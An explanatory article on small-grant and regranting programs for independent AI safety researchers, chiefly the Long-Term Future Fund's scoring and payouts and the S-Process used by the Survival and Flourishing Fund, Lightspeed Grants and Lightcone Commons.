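# Small-grant and regranting programs for independent AI safety researchers and their outcomes

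## What these programs are and how they have changed since 2017

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Most of it happens inside AI companies, universities and nonprofits, but a smaller part comes from independent researchers, who have no employer or university to fund and supervise their work. Since 2017, several funds and platforms have given them small grants, usually thousands to tens of thousands of dollars, after a light review. The main ones are the Long-Term Future Fund (closed in August 2026), Lightspeed Grants and its successor Lightcone Commons, and the regranting program of the online platform Manifund. In regranting, a donor or platform gives a budget to a chosen person, the regrantor, who recommends grants on their own judgment.

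### What the money pays for

Independent researchers have to find their own money for living costs, computing and travel, which a university covers for its researchers. Living costs tend to come first, since even a modest project means months without other income. Experiments on language models need rented chips or paid access to the models. Researchers also have to pay for flights and hotels to attend conferences, where outsiders can meet collaborators and future employers.

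Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public list of the platform's regrants, shows how they vary in size and purpose. In September 2025 a regrantor gave $32,000 to fund one person's three-month move into safety research and software engineering. In October one applicant got $500 to reach a conference in New York at short notice, and a student got $900 to present work at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In November a research project received $40,000. Support can also come as computing credits. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 in credits for its own computing service to people doing safety research on models with downloadable weights.

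Many of these grants are exploratory. They fund people or ideas that have no results yet, to find out whether they are promising. Their funders practise hits-based giving, which means they expect most grants to achieve little and a few large successes to make up for the rest.

That reasoning depends on how good the hits are, so it matters what counts as one. A useful measure is lasting work, meaning a research result, tool, career or organisation that is still in use or active two or more years after the grant. A finished paper or completed course is a much weaker sign of success, because it shows only that the grantee did what they promised. The two-year cutoff is arbitrary, but it requires that something outlive the grant. It also means that nobody can yet judge the grants of 2025 and 2026 by this measure.

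### Why large foundations seldom make small grants

A $20,000 grant takes more than a twenty-fifth of the work of a $500,000 one, because somebody still has to read the application, check the applicant, draw up an agreement and send the money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the large foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Giving away the same sum in $20,000 grants would take 1,800 decisions. At five hours each, that is more than four years of full-time work for one person. The Long-Term Future Fund needed nine years and more than 820 grants to give away just under $35 million.

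So foundations mostly make larger grants or pay other organisations to handle small ones. Astralis Foundation expected most grants from its 2026 call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, to be between $100,000 and $2 million, from a total of about $10 million. According to *Grantmaking*, the research organisation FAR.AI's description of its own program, Open Philanthropy provided $12 million for grants to academics and independent researchers. But FAR.AI was also short of people to evaluate applications, so it considered only researchers whom trusted experts had nominated. Open Philanthropy also gave $602,000 towards the 2025 operating expenses of EA Funds, the group that ran the Long-Term Future Fund, in effect covering part of the overhead that makes small grants unattractive to foundations.

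### What light scrutiny means in practice

Small funders keep evaluation manageable by checking less, starting with a short application form. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, the organisers estimated that applicants could fill in the form in one to two hours, and they held weekly co-working sessions for people who expected to procrastinate. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* has four required parts: what the applicant is working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and logistics. Applicants may give a full account of how their research will reduce the risk from AI, but the form doesn't require one.

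Small grants usually get a lighter review than large ones, though both can start with a short form. Astralis, which makes grants of up to $2 million, keeps its first application to under an hour. For a small grant, an evaluator may decide after a few hours spent reading the application, looking at earlier work and perhaps asking somebody who knows the applicant. The published reasoning can be very brief. Richard Ngo, a regrantor at Manifund, explained a $100,000 grant to Apart Research, which trains newcomers through short research projects, in a single sentence praising its hands-on approach. Ngo may well have known a good deal more than he wrote, but a donor reading the list cannot tell.

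Making grants quickly leads to mistakes. The organisers of Lightcone Commons concede that very few reliable ways exist to tell good grants from bad ones, and that applicants have a strong incentive to oversell themselves. They also maintain that many of the most effective grants are small. Both can be true, and together they explain why people keep running these programs and why it is hard to establish how well they work.

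### From 2017 to the summer of 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017, when few others made grants in AI safety. Donors paid into a common pool, and a group of fund managers, most of them part-time, evaluated and voted on applications. The fund officially covered humanity's long-term prospects in general, but in its last years it dealt mostly with AI.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund followed in 2019, with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as its main donor. Most of its money goes to organisations, but it introduced two methods that small-grant programs later borrowed. One is the S-Process, in which evaluators rank or value projects and software combines their judgments with the funders' trust in each evaluator to determine grants. The other is the speculation grant, a fast grant that one person makes before a funding round and that the round may later reimburse.

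These programs first boomed in 2022. Early that year, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched a philanthropic arm, the Future Fund, which gave budgets to many outside regrantors. In November, FTX went bankrupt and the Future Fund collapsed with it. Some grantees never received money they had already planned their year around.

Two smaller programs opened in 2023. One was Lightspeed Grants, which Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, organised largely with Tallinn's money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists 95 Lightspeed grants worth $9.62 million in its combined results. Of these, 42 were for $50,000 or less, and together they made up less than a tenth of the money. Although the program welcomed individuals, it spent most of its budget on larger projects, so its total is a poor guide to how much reached lone researchers.

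Manifund started its regranting program the same year, on a smaller scale. By mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million. About half of the 146 grants in the latest yearly cycle were for $5,000 or less, although several regrantors often funded the same project.

Meanwhile, the older funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, grew. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives a total of $34.33 million for that year's round, above the advance estimate of $10 million to $20 million. The fund's own share of the late-2023 round was $9.16 million. The fund accepted applications for another round until April 2026.

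The field then changed within a few weeks. Lightcone Commons, which applies the S-Process to a wider circle of donors, opened in July 2026. On 11 August, EA Funds announced the end of the Long-Term Future Fund and the start of a replacement (*Transformative AI Fund*, EA Forum, 2026). By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided its first round of grants. The pace made some people uneasy. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) suspected a return to "a period of freewheeling regranting much like 2022" and asked LessWrong readers which mistakes from 2022 to avoid this time.

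### The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund

Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained the decision in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The managers had decided together to step back, but Parikh spoke for himself in giving the reasons and warned that colleagues might disagree with some of them.

Other funders now ran high-volume programs for technical research, career changes, policy and field-building, and new donors with wealth from AI companies wanted to give away billions. Parikh doubted that evaluators' hours were the main bottleneck, and thought the field had a greater need for the ability to notice important considerations that others underrate and act on them quickly. Full-time grantmakers are badly placed to develop that ability because they spend so little time building organisations or doing technical work. The fund had therefore relied on people who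 did such work for most of the week and judged grants on the side. Yet Parikh also accepted that dedicated staff make it much easier to get through a large volume of small grants, and the fund's part-time panel was handling hundreds of small applications.

The managers also had other things to do that seemed to them more valuable. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons.

The remaining reason was that EA Funds belongs to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of the grants that most excited Parikh also brought the Centre the most legal risk: grants to individuals, to for-profit companies, and to work close to policy advocacy. Some also threatened its reputation. These grants took up disproportionate time, and Parikh had begun to adjust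 what the fund would consider to what the Centre could handle. Parikh thought the Centre's caution was reasonable but did not want to keep working under it. Most of the fund's grants caused no such trouble, but grants to individuals could, and they were a large part of the fund's purpose.

About $3.7 million remained. The managers set aside roughly three quarters of it, $2.8 million, for existing applicants and similar projects, and planned to distribute this mainly through the first Lightcone Commons round. The other $0.9 million or so went to the new fund as a seed grant. Parikh argued that donors would get the judgment they had paid for, because the old team would choose the recipients of the larger part. The team could also spend all of that money without lowering its funding bar (the lowest expected value at which it would make a grant) by much. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience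 Fund*, by the donor-advising organisation Giving What We Can, dates the final grants to late 2026.

The plan created a conflict of interest because Habryka was both a manager of the fund sending the money and the founder of the platform that would handle it. Lightcone waived its usual fees on the transfer, 3% for the platform and 2% for evaluators. One reader welcomed the waiver but replied that the selection of grantees posed a more serious conflict, because the field is so small that many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader considered this inevitable, and acceptable if everyone recognised it.

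Parikh argued against giving the fund's name to a new team because the fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. New managers using the old name would start with a reputation they had not earned, for better or worse. Giving What We Can's staff independently reached the same conclusion. They had evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and relied on it for their recommendations, but they declined to apply that evaluation to its successor.

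### The Transformative AI Fund

The successor is the Transformative AI Fund, run by Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis. Unlike Parikh, EA Funds has chosen a full-time team. The fund also has a narrower remit, centred on technical safety research and AI governance, along with the training, forecasting and field-building that support them. A minority of grants may go to other questions about advanced AI, such as whether digital minds could have experiences that matter morally. Work on biological or nuclear risks qualifies only where it overlaps with AI.

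EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000, with grants above $300,000 rare. Even the smallest typical grant is larger than many of Manifund's, and the largest are well beyond what one person needs for a few months' work. Individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with a new project can apply at any time, though the managers think the field is shorter of organisations than of trained people. The fund's seed money, which it rounds to $1 million, would cover about twenty grants of $50,000, so its future scale depends on how much more it raises.

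The managers promised to publish quarterly reports, starting before the end of 2026, and asked donors to judge them by those reports. None seems to have appeared by early December. In late November, Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* still described the fund as unevaluated and said a review would most likely come in early 2027, once there is a record to examine. It counted the seed grant as a good sign, since the old managers could have spent that money themselves. Outside vetting is currently scarce across the whole area. Of eight grantmakers and evaluators that Giving What We Can approached in 2026, only one was ready for assessment, and it funds nuclear weapons policy.

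The totals below cover very different periods, and the first three programs gave much of their money to organisations.

| Program | Who decides | Typical size | Speed | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund (2017–2026) | Mostly part-time fund managers, by vote | About $42,000 on average | Applications at any time | Just under $35 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (since 2019) | Evaluators and funders, through the S-Process | From $1,000 to $893,000 in late 2023 | Fixed rounds, with speculation grants in between | $34.33 million recommended in the 2025 round; over $100 million together with Lightspeed |
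| Lightspeed Grants (2023) | About five evaluators, through the S-Process | Half under about $55,000 | One round | $9.62 million |
| Manifund regranting (since 2023) | Individual regrantors | About half at $5,000 or less in the latest cycle | Any time | $5.1 million by mid-2026 |
| Lightcone Commons (since July 2026) | Funders, who can defer to evaluators they trust | No set range | Rounds about every three months, with direct grants in between | $15–25 million expected in the first round |
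| Transformative AI Fund (since August 2026) | Full-time team | $10,000–$150,000 | Applications at any time; no response times published yet | No total published yet; about $0.9 million in seed money |

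## Deciding by committee: the Long-Term Future Fund

From 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund took applications at any time. Its managers scored each application and averaged the scores. During the fund's busiest years, though, one manager usually decided on an application and the chair checked the decision.

### From form to payment

Applicants began with a form, which should take under two hours according to *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*, a post by a guest manager at a sister fund. When the fund stopped using fixed rounds, EA Funds invited requests from $1,000 to $500,000, or more in some cases. But the charity handling payments preferred not to process anything below about $2,000, one of the fund's managers recalled in Linchuan Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a public question session with the managers.

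The fund rejected some applications after a first reading. Judging by the acceptance rates in its payout reports, these desk rejections made up about a quarter of decisions between January 2022 and April 2023, and just under a fifth (153 of 825) in the next eleven months.

The chair assigned each remaining application to a lead manager, whom the Long-Term Future Fund called the principal investigator. According to the fund's August 2023 post *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, the lead assessed the likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, and gave a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold, which was 2.9 at the time.

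The checks behind a score varied. For a $17,000 biosecurity grant, Zhang asked an academic for frank comments, then checked the academic's reasoning with a researcher outside academia. Thomas Larsen, a guest manager, judged a $167,480 request from four people who wanted to extend a paper on detecting which statements language models represent as true. Larsen found their ideas reasonable but not amazing, and none of the four applicants had an established research record. Strong references, including one from an author of the original paper, made Larsen much keener on the grant.

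Averaging favours an application with one enthusiastic backer. Scores of 5, 2 and 2 average 3.0 and would have passed the August 2023 threshold, while three scores of 2.8 would have failed. The managers wanted this effect. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, explain that the fund leaned towards a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, because the managers thought individual excitement predicted rare large successes better than general agreement did. Their example is a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites for newcomers to AI safety. The lead manager strongly favoured it. Two others looked closely and doubted that it was good enough to fund, partly because the nonprofit was spread across about fifteen projects and weak ones might put newcomers off the field. The managers voted, and the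 grant passed.

Such votes were uncommon in 2023. Managers in Zhang's question session said that two or three people usually rated a grant, with more for large or borderline ones. One added that a single manager evaluated the vast majority, and the chair then checked the result. Asya Bergal, chair from February 2021, describes the same default in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). Even when a second person scored a grant, that score may not have been independent. At the ARM Fund, a sister fund with overlapping managers and the same scoring scale, the other managers read the lead's assessment before they score, according to the fund's *Our grantmaking process*.

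Approved applications then went through due diligence. Staff at Effective Ventures, the charity that EA Funds belonged to at the time, made these checks and paid the grantees. At the ARM Fund, this stage mostly concerns charity law, and almost every approved application passes. Legal limits could still change who paid. In *December 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues list two grants that they sent to a private funder instead: $50,000 for six months of general research by John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, and $60,000 for a former charity employee's independent study. The managers liked both, but a charity has to show public benefit, which is hard to prove for open-ended study.

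Approval and payment were therefore separate steps. Between May 2023 and March 2024, the managers approved 159 applications and recommended $6.29 million, while the fund paid 141 grants worth $5.36 million. Some of the difference may have been grants the fund had not yet paid. Grantees also sometimes withdrew after approval, as they did in late 2021 from three grants worth $102,000. Rejected applicants rarely learned why, though they could apply again with a stronger case.

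### What the managers looked for

The fund's published eligibility rules are broad enough that either a student paying for an online course or an established researcher could qualify. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) prints them in an appendix that Parikh wrote at the legal team's request. Applicants should be early in their careers, thinking of moving to more valuable work, or a few years into their field. They also need evidence that they can do what they propose, which can come from experience, credentials or "a particularly remarkable application". The project should have the potential to greatly benefit the long-term future, or the grant should help someone towards a career that might.

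Rules this loose exclude few serious applicants, so most of the selection happened in the scoring. The ARM Fund's list better shows what these managers valued. They wanted a concrete account of how the work would reduce the risk from AI, and they considered past achievements without requiring experience in AI safety. They asked whether more money would still do much good. They also valued what they might learn from a grant. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund backed Robert Miles's explanatory videos on AI safety when other funders were sceptical, partly to find out whether such videos could work, and it kept funding them.

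The managers counted possible harm against a project. They mainly feared that research would speed up AI progress or make dangerous systems look safer than they were. When two researchers asked for $40,000 to write academic papers based on their work on steering language models, the managers worried that better steering would also make the models more commercially useful. They approved the grant, and Zhang called such trade-offs a work in progress.

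Zhang also described the typical borderline applicant of 2023 as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who had shown some interest in catastrophic risks and whose abilities were above average but not exceptional. The applicant might have a mentor who was excited about the proposed research when the fund's managers were not. A stronger record or signs of unusual talent would raise Zhang's opinion, and hints of dishonesty or reckless behaviour would lower it. Zhang thought the median application with none of these signs would have been just above the fund's bar before November 2022 and a little below its bar afterward.

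Managers sometimes backed research whose direction they thought mistaken. Oliver Habryka recommended $220,000 for another year of work by Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher, although he strongly disagreed with most of Turner's choices of topic. Turner had drawn more insight from those topics than Habryka expected, and Habryka considered the fund's grants to Turner among its best of recent years. Habryka had engaged little with Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical work and knew nobody who could explain it simply, so he based his recommendation of $100,000 on references and on Kosoy's contributions to other discussions.

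Established grantees faced a stricter test. In a December 2020 question session, managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) said they would fund a project likely to fail, but would not renew the grant once it was clearly failing. They also thought their light process suited small projects but provided too little accountability for large ones. Habryka doubted that the team could evaluate an organisation well enough to justify giving it even $500,000 a year.

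### How the bar moved with the money

The Long-Term Future Fund's minimum score for a grant was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023. Bergal and colleagues calculated that the 2.5 threshold would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier in 2022. Their figure assumes that managers scored applications by the same standard throughout.

The first rise followed the collapse of FTX, and the later ones happened because the fund was short of cash. In early July 2023 it held $992,871, about one month's spending, and the managers had paused roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above their bar. Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, was replacing its direct grants with a temporary offer to add two dollars to each dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million.

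The fund could have softened these swings by saving in good years. It evened out spending over months, but by default did not save money for later years. The managers claimed no expertise in timing donations and couldn't invest idle money as well as large donors could. Donors had also complained about funds that were slow to spend. As a result, an applicant's chances depended a good deal on how much donors had given in the previous months.

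Parikh and Zhang wrote a set of fictional grants, based on real applications, to show donors what their money would fund. Parikh ranked the previous six months' applications by average score and worked out how far down the list various budgets would reach. The two then picked applications at random from each budget band, and Zhang altered and combined them. The table below shows the resulting grants. Each row lists those the fund would add if it raised that row's amount for six months.

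| Raised for six months | Matching threshold | Fictional grants added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Well above 2.9 | $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science PhD graduate to study failures of advanced models for a year |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $7,500 for a physics PhD student's four-month move into AI safety; $120,000 for a year of interpretability research, which studies how models work inside |
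| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher for nine months |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a PhD graduate to change research area after an earlier training grant brought no substantial results |
| $10 million | Lower than the fund had ever used | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers did not think especially valuable |

The August threshold of 2.9 fell between the second and third rows. The fund would have made its highest-scoring grants anyway, so a donor deciding whether to give that month needed to judge the marginal grants, in this case those between the $1 million and $5 million levels, rather than the fund's average or best work.

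The exercise is less exact than the table suggests. Managers scored carefully only near the threshold, because they were deciding whether an application would pass, and the scores did not track expected value per dollar. The short descriptions also leave out most of what the managers knew about an applicant's ability and fit for the project, which heavily influenced their decisions. A reader could reasonably prefer some grants in the $5 million row to some in the $1 million row.

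Another fictionalised list followed in November 2023, this time of requests the managers had narrowly rejected. It included $50,000 for a software engineer to spend six months moving into technical safety work, and the same amount for nine months of research on lie detectors for language models. The fund's bar for grants had peaked around September. By mid-2024 it was back near its early 2023 level, and Zhang and colleagues told donors to treat the rejected requests as examples of what the fund would now narrowly accept. For people who applied in autumn 2023, a rejection was therefore weak evidence about the quality of their idea.

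The managers also became stricter about funding mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network, because other organisations had begun to fund and hire in that area. They hoped a higher bar would push some researchers towards less crowded topics.

In November 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund published a third list, which mixes narrow acceptances with narrow rejections from the previous six months. Its nine fictionalised cases run from $6,000, for weekend work on replacing parts of a language model with readable programs, to $175,000 for three years of a PhD. The managers did not mark which they had accepted, so the list gives donors an idea of the projects near the bar but doesn't let applicants work out where the bar was. One reader complained about the missing decisions and asked whether some projects would have passed if they had cost 10–25% less.

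### What the fund paid out

The three payout reports from late 2021 to March 2024 cover the fund's fastest growth and the funding shortage that followed. Each mean grant size below is the total amount granted divided by the number of grants.

| Period | Grants | Total | Mean grant | Accepted after desk rejections | Accepted, all applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August–December 2021 | 34 | About $2.1 million | About $61,000 | 54% | – |
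| January 2022–April 2023 | 327 | $12.16 million | About $37,000 | 50.0% | 37.4% |
| May 2023–March 2024 | 141 | $5.36 million | About $38,000 | 23.7% | 19.3% |
| Whole life, 2017–2026 | 820+ | Just under $35 million | About $42,000 | – | – |

Three grants of $250,000 or more, which together made up nearly two fifths of the money, account for much of the high mean in late 2021. From 2022 the mean barely changed, even as the acceptance rate halved. The managers coped with the shortage by making fewer grants, about 13 a month, down from 20, rather than smaller ones. Weaker applications probably don't explain the drop, since in August 2023 the managers described the number and quality of applications as unusually high.

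The lifetime figures from EA Funds allow a rough estimate of the fund's grantmaking after March 2024. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) reported another 27 grants worth $1.65 million, and Bergal put spending in 2019 and 2020 at about $1.35 million a year. Adding these to the totals in the three reports gives about $24 million, which leaves at most about $11 million of the lifetime total for everything else, including the fund's first two years. The fund can therefore have given away no more than about $400,000 a month on average from April 2024 until its closure, compared with $760,000 in its busiest period.

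Bergal and colleagues list 62 public grants dated February to April 2023, worth $2.12 million. Of these, 34 (55% of the grants and 59% of the money) went to individuals or small teams for research on AI safety or governance, or for training towards it. Including five borderline cases, such as course fees and a place at a symposium, would bring both shares to about 63%. Some of the 34 recipients had a mentor or worked alongside an established group, so the share going to fully independent researchers was lower. Three months is a small sample, and the mix of grants changed later that year, when the managers reserved almost all their scarce money for alignment research.

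The 34 grants on the same list averaged about $37,000, but half were for roughly $15,000 or less. Turner's $220,000 and the $115,411 for a team Turner led raised the average, and together made up more than a quarter of the money.

### Why answers took so long

The fund's website promised an answer within eight weeks, and typically in four. Bergal reported a median response time of 29 days for January 2022 to April 2023, consistent with the typical wait given on the website. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, close to the promised maximum. Bergal warned that the mean was unstable, and the two figures cover different periods, but the gap between them suggests that a minority of applicants waited for months. Bergal confirmed that a small number of applications had taken a very long time. The fund also could not reliably meet applicants' own deadlines.

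Growth was the main cause. The fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants in 2020. Between March 2022 and March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants. Most managers gave the fund three to ten hours a week, and Parikh was the only full-time employee of EA Funds. One manager estimated the fund's total staffing at about one and a half full-time people. If each full-time person works 1,800 hours a year, that comes to roughly three hours per application, including correspondence and administration.

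The switch to rolling applications, which Bergal had championed, added to the strain. Under the old system of three rounds a year, managers could plan for a short busy stretch. Now they had to track hundreds of separate deadlines, with no line manager to hold them to regular hours. Bergal still thought the switch had given the fund access to good projects that other funders missed. The collapse of FTX then sent more applicants to the fund and made each decision more consequential.

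Hiring more fund managers helped less than one might expect, because each one added work for the chair, who was already the bottleneck. The chair assigned applications, chased deadlines and gave most decisions a second review. Bergal spent the most time on applications that the newest managers had evaluated. Managers who seemed weaker also took up more time, because Bergal did not trust their summaries and felt compelled to read the full application. The strongest candidates tended to be busy with their own research, and Bergal wasn't sure they should give it up to evaluate applications.

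The fund's managers also discussed grants less, and a fund that relies on several people's judgment loses much of the benefit if they have no time to disagree. Bergal said the fund's culture had gone from "lively epistemic forum" to "solitary grantmaking machine". When someone asked which grants caused the most controversy, one manager replied that the team had been too overwhelmed to discuss them much.

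Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, described another problem in a reply to Bergal. Kagan wrote that managers with little time relied on their personal networks, so applicants they already knew or had heard about were much more likely to get money. The fund found it easy to support people from the effective altruism and rationalist communities, but was less likely to notice promising outsiders. Kagan wanted managers with more time, even if they had less expertise. Of about 200 recent applicants, 50–60% had heard of the fund through the effective altruism community, according to figures from the question session. This fits Kagan's account, though the figures describe who applied and not who succeeded.

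The shortage of money in 2023 slowed decisions further. Managers held back applications that had passed the old bar, tried to find other funders for them, and deliberated longer over borderline cases. One critic in the session argued that a fund unable to meet its own deadlines was failing at the basics, and that donors should look elsewhere for an alternative to Open Philanthropy. Parikh agreed that the fund should be faster and set more honest expectations, but said other funders in the field drew similar complaints. A commenter with long experience of fundraising guessed that a funder that answers within two months is faster than about 80% of foundations. But a long wait is harder for an applicant with no salary than for an established charity.

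Bergal considered hiring a full-time chair, dividing the chair's duties, going back to fixed rounds, or turning the managers into independent regrantors. The fund chose to add staff time, and Zhang began working on it almost full-time in 2023. But in an undated notice, *Evaluation Process Update*, EA Funds told individuals to expect longer waits after a pause in grantmaking, while the fund dealt first with registered charities in the United States and Britain.

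### What the payout reports leave out

Grantees could ask the fund not to report their grants. Only two did so for the late 2021 report. In the next period 52 did, or 16% of grantees, and their grants totaled $1.41 million. Between May 2023 and March 2024, the fund left another 13 grants out of the public record and listed 25 without the grantees' names. Those 38 grants made up about a quarter of the money.

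Bergal had ended compulsory reporting because it seemed to put off some good applicants, and still supported the change when leaving. Zhang had become more doubtful about it by 2024. Anonymity is meant to protect privacy and keep dangerous information from spreading, but Zhang suspected that some grantees asked for it because a public funding source can be a nuisance, though at least one other manager disagreed. Outsiders cannot follow an unnamed researcher's career, so they cannot check whether an anonymous grant led to lasting work.

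The fund also published less of its reasoning over time. In late 2021, many grants came with at least a short explanation from the manager responsible. The next report explains about 15 of its 327 grants at any length, and the one after that highlights six of 141. Most of the others got a single line with a name, a purpose and an amount. Bergal stopped requiring detailed reports when applications overwhelmed the team, judging that making more good grants was worth the loss of public explanation. Zhang and colleagues warned that their six highlighted grants were probably unrepresentative of the average grant, and certainly of the marginal one.

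The largest gap in the reports is outcomes. Managers wrote most entries within months of the decision, when there was little to report, so most entries record what the money was for but not what came of it. A few mention results. Joshua Clymer, for example, spent $1,500 on rented chips and published a test of whether models trained to follow easy instructions also follow hard ones. The reports have no information on what happened to rejected applicants. Later reviews have tried to report some of the missing results for grantees.

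## Deciding by pooled rankings: Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons have all used some version of the S-Process. Each evaluator controls a share of the money and sets out how they would spend it, and software combines these plans so that evaluators don't pay for the same thing twice. The evaluators don't have to reach a common verdict, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund combined its managers' opinions of an application into one average score.

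### How the S-Process divides the money

Evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each project. This marginal value usually falls as a project gets more money, because the most useful spending comes first. Suppose an evaluator has $60,000 to allocate and values the first dollar for project Alpha at 10 points and the first dollar for project Beta at 6, and every $10,000 a project receives lowers the value of its next dollar by one point. The software gives Alpha the first $40,000. Another dollar is then worth 6 points at either project, so the software splits the remaining $20,000 evenly, which brings Alpha to $50,000 and Beta to $10,000.

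An evaluator can't get more money for a favourite by multiplying all their points by a thousand, because the points only determine the order in which that evaluator's own share is distributed.

Funders rank evaluators in the same way. A funder might assign the first $500,000 to Alice's choices, then divide any further money between Alice and Bob. The S stands for simulation, since funders can see, before committing anything, which grants would result from giving $1 million, $2 million or nothing, or from trusting Bob more than Alice. In the late-2023 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, evaluators also voted on which topics to discuss, argued about them in meetings and revised their values before the final calculation.

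Several people often want to fund the same project. In Lightspeed's version, if four evaluators each gave a project $1,000, the software charged each of them $250 and returned the other $750. It then spent each evaluator's refund on the next projects in their ranking, and repeated the process until there was almost nothing left to refund.

Lightcone Commons divides shared costs in proportion to funders' budgets. Suppose funder A has $3 million and wants a project to get $100,000, while funder B has $1 million and wants it to get $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, and B pays the remaining $50,000.

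| Part of the grant | Funder A pays | Funder B pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| Next $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total | $75,000 | $75,000 |

A has three times B's budget, but they pay the same amount because only B wanted to go beyond $100,000. Acting alone, A would have spent $100,000 and B $150,000. The money they save goes to the next projects on their lists.

Funders could exploit this rule. If A left the project off its list, B would pay the whole $150,000, and A would have another $75,000 for projects that nobody else wanted. Evaluators are also tempted to leave popular projects to their colleagues. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-Process, discussed the problem in a 2026 conversation with Manifund co-founder Austin Chen. He said funders should decide last, after reviewing the evaluators' reasoning, so that they can withhold money from anyone who seems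 to be gaming the system. To do this, they would have to read closely enough to notice that a good project is missing from someone's list, which is hard with hundreds of applications.

Each evaluator spends a separate share of the money, so one who ranks a project first can fund it even if everyone else ranks it last. A project that all of them mildly like may get nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund intends this, and warns that its grants don't represent the group's average opinion. The Long-Term Future Fund also favoured projects that an evaluator was enthusiastic about, but a colleague's low score could still put an application below the threshold. In the S-Process, a sceptical evaluator can argue against a grant or publicly disown it after the round, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund marks with an asterisk. Nobody disowned a grant in late 2023.

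### How speculation grants work

A full round takes months, which is too long for somebody who needs money for rent or computing time now. Speculation grants provide money sooner. A funder gives a trusted person, the grantor, a budget from which to make grants without anyone else's approval. If the grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project goes back into the grantor's budget. The project receives anything above that, so an allocation of $60,000 would bring it another $50,000. If the round allocates nothing, the project keeps its $10,000 and the grantor's budget is not replenished.

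One person can therefore act fast, because nobody else has to agree first and a bad choice loses no more than the grant. If the evaluators endorse a grantor's choices, the grantor can keep reusing the same budget. Lightcone also encourages funders to increase the budgets of grantors whose projects evaluators rate highly, and to repay part of any grant that narrowly missed the round's cut-off.

Repayment shows that the evaluators liked a project, but most research has no results by the next round, so grantors learn what evaluators like sooner than which projects succeed. Habryka wants speculation grants to encourage risk-taking, but a grantor who hopes to recover the money has a reason to pick projects that evaluators will easily recognise as good.

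Grantors and evaluators can differ widely on how much a program should receive. In 2023, one or more grantors gave $885,000 to the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program (MATS), which pairs new researchers with mentors. Evaluators in the Lightspeed and Survival and Flourishing Fund rounds later recommended a combined $345,818. MATS kept the full $885,000, as the fund's rules allowed. Across the fund's late-2023 announcement, speculation grants and one direct grant from Jaan Tallinn exceeded the evaluators' recommendations by $2.51 million.

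### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's yearly round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund now runs one main S-Process round a year and expects each to take six to eight months. After the April 2026 deadline, it planned to announce recommendations in September and pay grants by the end of the year. Six evaluators were to distribute $10 million to $20 million on the main track, and two smaller tracks, on freedom and fairness, were to have three more evaluators each.

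The fund also uses speculation grants to screen applications. An applicant who hasn't convinced at least one grantor to make a speculation grant can enter the round only if an evaluator adds the application by hand. This rarely happens, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had already received a speculation grant.

Independent researchers also face a legal obstacle, because the fund requires a nonprofit project to have charity status or a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives the money on the project's behalf. Chen said many people had asked Manifund to sponsor them for the latest round. He had applied to the fund himself and found the application more complicated than any other he had seen. Habryka complained that applicants had to enter answers in several places and could lose a grant by missing one. But Chen praised the fund for giving unrestricted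 grants and for making speculation grants fairly quickly.

Habryka had tried for years to simplify the application. He told Chen that he finally decided to build a separate platform because the fund blocked speculation grants to advocacy organisations. By his account, about 25 organisations had expected to get money that way and now had to wait for the full round. He estimated the delayed grants at $3 million to $10 million. This is one side of a dispute, from someone who was about to launch an alternative.

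He also objected to making every evaluator look at every application, including those outside their expertise. Someone familiar with the fund's rounds later clarified that evaluators must skim all the applications but evaluate only some of them. Skimming hundreds of applications still takes a lot of time, but it makes an unusual project more likely to be seen by the one evaluator who would strongly support it.

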